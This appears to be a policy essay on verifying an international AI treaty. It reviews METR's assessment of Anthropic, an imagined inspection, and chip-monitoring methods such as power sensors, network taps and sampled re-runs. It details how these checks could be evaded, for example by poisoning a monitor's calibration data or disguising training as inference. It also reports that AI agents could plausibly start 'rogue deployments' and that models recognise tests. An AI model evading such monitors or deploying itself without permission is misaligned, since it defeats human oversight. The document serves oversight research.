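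METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR did have the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the missing material mattered to its findings. A treaty could usefully copy that rule, since readers would at least know where the gaps were.

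Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. The alleged staff shortage may be the easiest problem to fix, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

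An earlier pilot gives some support to the complaint about independence. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

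METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, it judged that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. The evaluators' lack of authority is a bigger problem than any reluctance to criticise, because Anthropic invited them in and, as Gyges points out, can also send them away.

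Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. An American national bank cannot expel its examiners, who have a legal right to examine all its affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank pays fees to their agency but does not choose which examiners it sends. METR has none of these powers. Even examiners with such powers may not use them in time, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still open.

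The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, extends the idea of outside checks to more companies but does not make them compulsory. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names executives from six companies that signed, namely Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, and Basu lists the same six. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

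1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

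The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so neither Washington nor Beijing would necessarily see their findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also come close to an agreement to test each other's models. They have done this once before, in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results. A rival knows where to look for faults and has a strong incentive to find them, but it also has a commercial reason to exaggerate them. Neither company will be keen to show the other an unreleased model. Mutual testing could show whether a model passes a test, but not how the company that built it uses it in research.

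None of these arrangements gives Chinese officials, companies or inspectors any access. All six signatories of the accord are American, and the evaluators at Anthropic work there at Anthropic's invitation.

Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra questions whether verification should be the priority, and argues that evaluators should first help produce and publish much more evidence about the risks. This is a strong objection to any plan for verifying that a company's safeguards are "adequate". A waiting period is easier to check because it applies to a particular model between two dates.

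### An imagined inspection of a waiting period

Suppose a treaty requires every frontier laboratory to wait 60 days after training a new model before using it for research on more capable ones. A laboratory declares that it finished a model on 1 March. American and Chinese inspectors arrive together on 10 May, ten days after the wait ended.

The laboratory has already filed a hash, or fingerprint, of the final weights. It has also declared that the model has 500 billion weights, and that 20,000 chips trained it on 11.5 trillion tokens in 50 days. The inspectors first check whether these figures agree. By the usual rule of thumb, the training needed

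6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.15 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 20,000 of them would perform the same number of operations in 50 days. Because these figures have to agree, anyone who falsifies one has to falsify several others. Their agreement doesn't prove that the declaration is true, since an accountant could have worked backwards to make the numbers fit.

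The finishing date is easier to manipulate. The laboratory could have had a usable model in January, used it for research, adjusted its weights slightly on 1 March and declared only the March version. To rule this out, the inspectors ask for the copies of the model that the laboratory saved during training and the date most employees first got access. Brinsa calls the equivalent date at Anthropic one of the most useful in METR's assessment. The inspectors still depend on the laboratory to hand over every saved copy.

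Next they choose which records to read. The laboratory's log lists 40,000 research jobs during the wait and the AI model that worked on each. The inspectors pick 200 at random. If 1% of the jobs used the new model illegally, the inspectors have an 87% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, the chance falls to 18%. They can improve the odds by concentrating on the jobs that used the most compute. Random selection does not protect against a false log, though, and an engineer could have left jobs out or entered an older model's name.

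The inspectors then choose employees from a staff list and interview each one without a manager in the room. They ask specific questions, such as which model wrote an engineer's code in the second week of March, because general impressions are less reliable. For example, in informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If the treaty also required human approval of experiments, inspectors could use the same interviews to test whether managers understood what they had approved. The inspectors rely on the host to provide a complete staff list and to promise not to punish anyone who talks.

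The logs also have to match the amount of work the chips did. Twenty thousand chips provide 28.8 million chip-hours in 60 days. Suppose the logs account for 27 million, including customer service, safety work and recorded maintenance. The missing 1.8 million, about 6%, is like the material unaccounted for in a nuclear plant's records. The chips may have been idle for those hours, but if they ran at the same speed as in training, they could have performed about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The new model needs about 10^12 operations per token, so it could have read or written about 2.6 trillion tokens, enough to provide a very large amount of research assistance.

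Electricity readings might show whether the chips were idle, but the host would supply those readings too, unless the inspectors had installed the meters. Inspecting this site would not reveal research on chips that the laboratory had rented elsewhere or never declared.

The inspectors could report that the declared figures were consistent, that they found no breach in the 200 jobs and that 6% of the chip time was unexplained. They could not rule out that someone had used the model early. They would list every request the laboratory refused and send the same report to both governments. Each government would have to decide whether the unexplained 6% was ordinary bookkeeping or grounds for a second visit, and the treaty would need to specify beforehand how large a gap triggers one.

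### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector from the rival country would see much that the laboratory wants to hide. The model weights are probably its most valuable file, but they are relatively easy to guard because nobody can memorise 500 billion numbers, and the host can ban devices, search visitors and limit how much data leaves the building. Research methods are harder to protect because a valuable trick may fit in one sentence, which an inspector could remember. An inspector could also learn how the laboratory monitors its network, which would help somebody break in later.

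The American experience suggests that companies would strongly resist this. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material it cannot share publicly, and the imagined inspection depends on those figures. The company let METR see far more than METR could publish. It removed details from METR's report because they might help competitors, so it would be unlikely to give them to a Chinese inspector. A laboratory in Hangzhou would presumably withhold similar details from an American one.

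Inspectors can leak secrets without meaning to. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models in March 2026, and in May systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate with confidential files on every frontier laboratory in both countries would attract much more capable attackers.

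Managed access is the most developed of the proposed answers. Inspectors get enough access to answer an agreed question, while the host hides whatever is unrelated. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. In an AI laboratory, a screen might show each job's date, chip count and model name but hide its code. Both governments know these rules from chemical inspections, but neither has tried them on the other's AI laboratories. The rules would work well for checking dates and quantities, but less well for checking what an experiment was for, because the evidence may be in the hidden code.

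Inspectors could test a model at a neutral facility, a data centre that neither government controls alone. The laboratory would bring the weights, and both sides would watch the tests and then wipe the machines. An ordinary data centre could handle the computing, but the weights would have to leave the laboratory, which is what the laboratory most wants to avoid. Testing in a sealed room inside the laboratory would solve that problem, provided the inspectors could trust the room. Both arrangements are still proposals for US-China verification, with no track record between rivals.

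The two sides could build measuring devices together so that both can trust them, but this is the least ready of the four ideas. They could build ten identical devices, then let the inspectors choose one to use and take several others apart to check for tampering. If the host had rigged one of the ten, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of choosing it for use. The nuclear Trilateral Initiative never settled how both sides could trust such a device. The problem is harder for AI because a leading AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and nobody can examine them all.

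Tests that return only pass or fail draw on the information barrier that the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied for checking plutonium. A computer would run the agreed test, compare the result with a fixed limit and show inspectors only whether the model passed. Laboratories already run automated tests routinely, so the testing itself is fairly mature, but methods for sharing only the answer with a rival in a trustworthy way are not. The laboratory would also have to prove that the model it submitted was the one it used. The filed hash can help with this only if inspectors can check it against the weights on the working servers.

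Even one yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If inspectors could change the limit with each question, ten answers would be enough to place a secret number in one of 1,024 ranges. The governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and restrict how often anyone could ask them.

A pass-or-fail test also needs a result that both sides would interpret in the same way, which could be a score on a biology test or the date of a training run. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment would be unsuitable because it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it even after seeing it in full.

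## How the use of AI chips could be checked

The inspectors in the imagined laboratory had to rely largely on records that the host supplied. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement try to reduce this dependence with evidence from the hardware, such as where the chips are, how much power they draw and what data passes between them.

### Why most proposals watch chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a model's weights in seconds, but the supply of frontier chips depends on a handful of companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centres also need a lot of electricity and cooling, which outsiders can often see. *Verifying International Agreements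 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on accounting for chips, because electricity and algorithms have many more uses outside large-scale AI.

A rough calculation shows how many chips a large training run takes. Suppose the run needs 10^26 operations, the size above which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a model. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so the run needs

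10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips.

These figures are illustrative and assume that each chip works at about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. The older A100 could not reach that speed in the number format assumed here, and a developer would need fewer of the newer, faster chips. The run would take about 20 times as many operations as training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that took roughly 5 × 10^24. That is still not large for a frontier laboratory. Baker and colleagues noted that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. At the assumed speed, 300,000 chips could finish the run in ten days.

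Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed size. The lowest limit is 10^24 operations, in the MIRI draft, and the highest is 10^27. The same arithmetic gives the hardware needed for a 100-day run at each size, assuming one megawatt (MW) per thousand chips.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
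| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW |

A low limit is therefore much harder to police than a high one. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days.

The available methods differ in what they can prove, how much the host has to reveal and how close they are to being usable.

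| Method | What it can show | What the host must reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many chips exist and who holds them | Sales, deliveries and sites | Partial records exist, but no joint register |
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are | Nothing to a satellite; electricity use to a power inspector | In use |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared work | Samples of every permitted kind of work | Tested on single chips |
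| Network taps | Which data entered and left | Fingerprints of the traffic, and some of the traffic itself | Designed, with a pilot under construction |
| Mechanisms in chips | Potentially the exact code, model and amount of computing | Records that the chip produces | Basic security features on sale; treaty versions proposed |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work happened as described | Code, data and weights for the sampled work | Research prototypes and a pilot |

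### Counting chips from factory to data centre

To create a chip register, inspectors would record each AI chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. They would later visit the data centre and check a random selection of chips against the register. Owners would have to show inspectors any broken chip before scrapping it, because otherwise they could report working chips as broken and send them to a secret site.

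The register would prove that a chip existed and, after a visit, where it was on that day, but not what it was doing. The host would have to disclose its purchases and the size and location of its data centres, including any that its armed forces use. China makes some AI chips of its own, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC and its suppliers.

New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret production of frontier chips is infeasible today, and that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.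 Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project wants to do better in Plan A, its proposal for a US-China agreement. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, ten times as many as the 10^26 run needs. Those chips would probably have many different owners, but tracking 98.5% may still not be enough.

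### What is visible from outside

Satellites can look for large data centres without the host country's permission. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, which usually takes rows of cooling towers or large water chillers to remove, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building surrounded by cooling towers is unusual.

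The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. An image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

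Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. A 10 MW load is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a site. An inspector would also need the cooperation of the local power company or the host government.

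Both methods are already in use. Epoch AI combined satellite pictures with building permits and company documents to locate about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. The 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 29 MW, enough for a satellite to find them if they were all in one place and nobody was trying to hide them. A satellite picture would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

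### Checking declared work at the power cable

Most schemes for checking how AI chips are used begin with a declaration, in which the operator lists which models ran, with what code and data, on which chips and when. This gives the other government specific claims to test, though it proves nothing by itself. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check that the declared work really happened, that it was permitted, and that the known data centres did no undeclared work.

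Inspectors could clamp their own sensor to a chip's power supply, because the chip's software can report false readings but cannot alter the sensor's. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured one Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time, although it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth less reliably until they added a test for the moments when training updates the weights.

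A monitor trained on examples of cheating may miss new kinds of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore describes a monitor built only from recordings of permitted work, which flags anything that looks different. The permitted work, on an H200 chip, was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. In a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

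At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 29,000 chips would set off about 3,300 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since the recordings were short and mostly of an idle chip. Even a correct alarm would mean only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be innocent. Inspectors would need a far more accurate monitor, or would have to watch only a small sample of the chips.

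The operator can also sabotage the recordings from which the monitor learns. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training, with no extra alarms to reveal the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the original recordings, which means seeing a sample of every kind of work the operator wants to declare. They would also have to test the monitor regularly with training that closely resembles permitted work. Kimpson used a tiny model on one chip, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in a data centre serving many models.

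A power meter is much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the most hidden work that a perfect meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. On A100 chips, the worst case was 116%. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler format may run twice as fast. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule the researchers designed to avoid detection still hid at least 41%.

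The bound fell to 5.9% in the best case, when the inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed. If the same percentage applied to 29,000 H100s, which are rated for about 2.5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, 1.5 × 10^25 operations could be hidden. That would be tolerable under a limit of 10^27, but it is 15 times the MIRI draft's limit.

### Tapping the network

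Hidden work is of little use to the operator if its results cannot leave the data centre. In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggested a "digital perimeter" that would keep a sealed record of a cluster's traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have since designed a device for this purpose. It would work as follows:

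1. The device sits on every cable that connects the chips to the outside world.
2. It evens out the timing of messages and overwrites spare fields in their headers, where an operator could hide a signal.
3. It computes a hash of each message's contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching contents to a sealed facility, where a computer checks that the declared model really produced them.

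Optical splitters copy the light in the cable, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built, which avoids the problem that the nuclear Trilateral Initiative left unsolved, at least for the capture of evidence.

The taps make it harder to send the results of hidden work out of the building unnoticed, but they do not prevent the work itself. They do this only if guards or cameras ensure that no data leaves by another cable, by radio or on a portable drive. The operator must also store all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

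Taps on the outer cables should be affordable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates their initial cost at less than 0.01% of that of the data centre. Tapping the traffic between chips would reveal much more about what they are computing, but there is far more of that traffic, and Cankaya expects that these taps would have to be introduced in stages.

Governments could also limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to share their updates to its weights, while chips that answer questions mostly send text. Over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, an uncompressed update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. This would greatly slow conventional training, but researchers are developing methods that share updates less often and compress them. The limit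 would leave ample room for ordinary chat traffic but would disrupt video services, which send much more data.

### Mechanisms built into chips

The chip itself is the best place to record what it does. A chip could be designed not to start with altered software, to keep a signed log of the code it ran, or to stop working unless it received a fresh licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a job used, what data went into it and which training techniques the developer applied. Such chips might also let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights.

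Some of the components already exist. Many chips check their software when they start, and some can process encrypted data without exposing it to the machine's owner. Companies buy these features to protect themselves from hackers. Under an arms-control agreement, however, the chip's owner may be the one trying to defeat the features, with a government's resources and unlimited physical access. Kimpson and colleagues observe that the tamper-resistant monitoring software needed for such an agreement does not yet exist.

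Today's chips can still provide some useful evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used activity readings that Nvidia chips already produce. According to Kimpson, their method identified training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% for one disguise that the software had not been trained on. An operator could also give inspectors false readings, which is harder with a sensor on the cable.

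Distrust between the governments is a more basic obstacle. American companies design most of the leading chips, so Beijing would have to accept that a monitoring feature contained no hidden means of spying on Chinese data centres or switching them off. Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for tampering, which found that no single technique offers enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update also cannot remove a hardware flaw once the chip is in a server.

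Built-in mechanisms also take the longest to introduce. Engineers would have to finish and test the designs, chipmakers would have to adopt them, and data centres might have to replace millions of older chips. Network taps and power sensors could be introduced sooner because technicians could fit them to existing hardware.

### Re-running a sample of the work

To check a declared training run of, say, 100 days, inspectors could have the operator divide it into one-minute segments and file hashes of the starting weights, code, data and finishing weights for each one. Once the hashes were filed, the operator could no longer change its account. The inspectors would then choose segments at random, re-run them on a separate computer and compare the results. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed re-running declared training as part of an early plan for monitoring chips, and later researchers have extended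 the idea to inference.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspectors check n at random, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of segments are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly matters, so the method can work for very large runs. For the same chance, inspectors need about 3,000 checks if 0.1% of segments are false, and 30,000 if 0.01% are.

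A 100-day run contains 144,000 one-minute segments, so checking 300 of them would repeat about 0.2% of the work. Repeating them on 1% of the original number of chips would take roughly three weeks. But if 1% of a 10^26-operation run were falsely reported, the hidden work would amount to 10^24 operations, enough for an entire training run at the MIRI draft's limit. The inspectors would have to decide how much hidden work they could tolerate before choosing how many segments to check.

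The formula also holds only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. Honest work can be hard to reproduce exactly because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Inspectors could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest operator might hide something within the tolerance. They could also require software that always performs the operations in the same order. Another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

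Prototypes exist for commercial customers who want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that records the numbers passing between blocks of a model's layers. The customer picks some blocks and recomputes them in a protected area of a processor. If the company has substituted a cheaper model, the numbers will not match.

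Re-running requires more disclosure than any other method, because the checking computer needs the weights, the code and the data. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping that computer disconnected from all outside networks. Its fallback, if the technique matures, is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs.

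These checks cover only the work that the operator has declared. If the operator ran a secret project on a thousand chips overnight, inspectors could check every declared segment without finding anything wrong. They would need power sensors, network taps or chip logs to confirm that the declared work filled the chips' time, and the register to confirm that they knew about all the chips.

### How soon the tools could be ready

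Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification. Three are technical: chip features, network taps, and power sensors backed by re-running. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one caught it. But the failures might well be related, because a government that controls the site, the staff and the power supply could undermine several layers at once.

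The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who work on site, question employees and examine the hardware could already make it very hard to train a model in secret. The two views are compatible if the rule concerns large training runs in declared buildings. Inspectors would find it much harder to notice a small hidden job among thousands of permitted ones.

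Engineers have started to build and attack the technical tools. Amodo, a hardware firm, is assembling a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, another company, has fitted H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. Part of the aim is to learn which combinations of tools survive and what they cost, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

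Progress appears slow. *Fides*, an open-source project building a software version of a network tap, summarises a status report by Amodo on the 17 pieces of engineering its approach needs. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reported in July 2026 that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Counting from then, it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That could be too late for a ban on automated AI research if the AI Futures Project is right that such research will arrive in 2027.

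*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* proposes that all countries start by declaring their computing infrastructure and temporarily stopping the training of new models, while continuing to run existing ones. This would be simpler to check because sensors would only have to distinguish training from inference, which they already do fairly well on single chips. But they could not distinguish a model helping a customer from one designing its successor, because both are inference.

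## Where checks on AI research fail

The checks described so far work best on large training runs in declared buildings, but a lot of AI research needs neither. Researchers may think of a new training method, test it on a few chips, and move it to a large data centre only once it works, so inspectors there would see only the last step.

### Small experiments among ordinary jobs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2025) used the original papers to estimate how much computing went into the experiments behind 36 improvements to pretraining. The developers of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used these improvements. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips, or under a limit on operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2 (2019). The experiments behind the Transformer,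 the design that today's language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations.

These are tiny amounts for a frontier laboratory. The 20,000 chips in the imagined inspection could run an experiment of 10^21 operations in about two minutes, and the 6% of chip time that the inspectors could not explain would be enough for 2,600 such experiments. Small experiments also look like ordinary business, because a company adapting a model for a bank runs much the same kind of code as a researcher testing a training method.

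Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of eight H100s outside the laboratories effectively undetectable, because no known method could reliably find all of them. The MIRI draft treaty, which Scher co-wrote, lets anyone train a model with up to 10^22 operations without permission. Its separate ban on some research would still apply below that limit, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing a breach on that scale.

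The best reply is that a discovery is worth little until somebody uses it in a large training run. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones, and Barnett's figures mostly leave out the later tests that show which ideas still work, along with all the failed attempts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that two changes produced 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch to Transformers from an older design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. Scher therefore wants inspectors to review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared, unpublished methods. A secret research group could then make discoveries but could not use them on those clusters.

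This is a good argument against giving up on research limits, but it has weak points. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of up to 10^18 operations and extrapolated the results to 10^23. The Transformer also took little compute to discover, even though its benefits came at large scale, so a need for scale may delay the benefits of secret research without preventing the research. In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, which inspectors would notice much more easily, but researchers who had to hide would presumably use less compute.

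### Training by trial and error

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large fraction of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, is inference. Suppose a laboratory generates ten attempts at each problem and trains on only one. By the usual rule of thumb, it performs 20 inference operations per weight for every six training operations, so inference makes up 77% of the total computation. Enforcing a rule that freezes training but allows inference would require detecting the remaining 23%.

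Nobody outside the companies knows how large this gap is, because developers publish very little about how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning. The forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only a model's total training operations, or the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough.

But learning from the attempts still means changing the weights. If inspectors can compare the weights on the working servers with a filed hash, the lab will have to explain any change. Inspectors can also regularly test declared models for improvements that the declared training doesn't explain. Scher lists this among 28 possible checks, but warns that models increasingly recognise tests, so a surprising score is only a reason to investigate. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments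 to test whether limiting the speed of links between chips would block training on real AI hardware.

A compute cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose would avoid part of the problem by counting both training and the inference that supports research. But inspectors would have to identify which inference supports research, which is hard because a model solving coding problems for practice does much the same thing as one solving them for a customer.

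### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

A limit set at a fixed number of computing operations allows more capable models every year, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The MIRI draft assumed that the compute needed falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

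Other estimates fall outside even that range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same, a figure that excludes gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the other extreme.

If training needs fall by a factor f each year, a model that takes C operations today will fit under a limit of L operations after

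ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(f) years.

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations today, using the MIRI draft's limits of 10^24 operations for the ban and 10^22 for the approval requirement.

| Yearly fall in training needs | Source | Years until the model fits under 10^24 | Years until it fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, data and size fixed | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 | 13.3 |
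| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues, in the draft | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high estimate | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, the treaty's authorities would have to cut the limit by 90% every year to keep it equally strict. They could not do this for long, because sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year at 40% of their rated speed. After about 2.7 years of tenfold improvement, that would be enough to train the model in the table. The authorities would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects control through compute to become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

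Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of using a finished model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices depend on competition between sellers as well as on technology, and they are a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs to train a model. The 13-fold fall therefore does not belong in the table, though it suggests that a copied model will become cheaper to run.

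The table probably makes a compute limit look weaker than it would be under a treaty. Some of the fall in training needs comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a treaty stopped the training of larger models, a hidden project could use distillation to catch up with today's best models, but it would need other methods to pass them because distillation requires a more capable teacher.

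Research also reduces training needs, and a treaty might prohibit much of it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. In the growth model described earlier, progress is proportional to effort. If effort fell to 10%, the yearly improvement would shrink from tenfold to about 1.26-fold, and the two years in the table would become 20. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it would be far too optimistic if AI took over the research. Still, the calculation shows how much a compute limit depends on a research ban, which is difficult to check.

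### Chips outside the register

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because they could run both experiments and the AI models that design those experiments. Investigators would probably be unable to trace about a million chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't fully rule one out.

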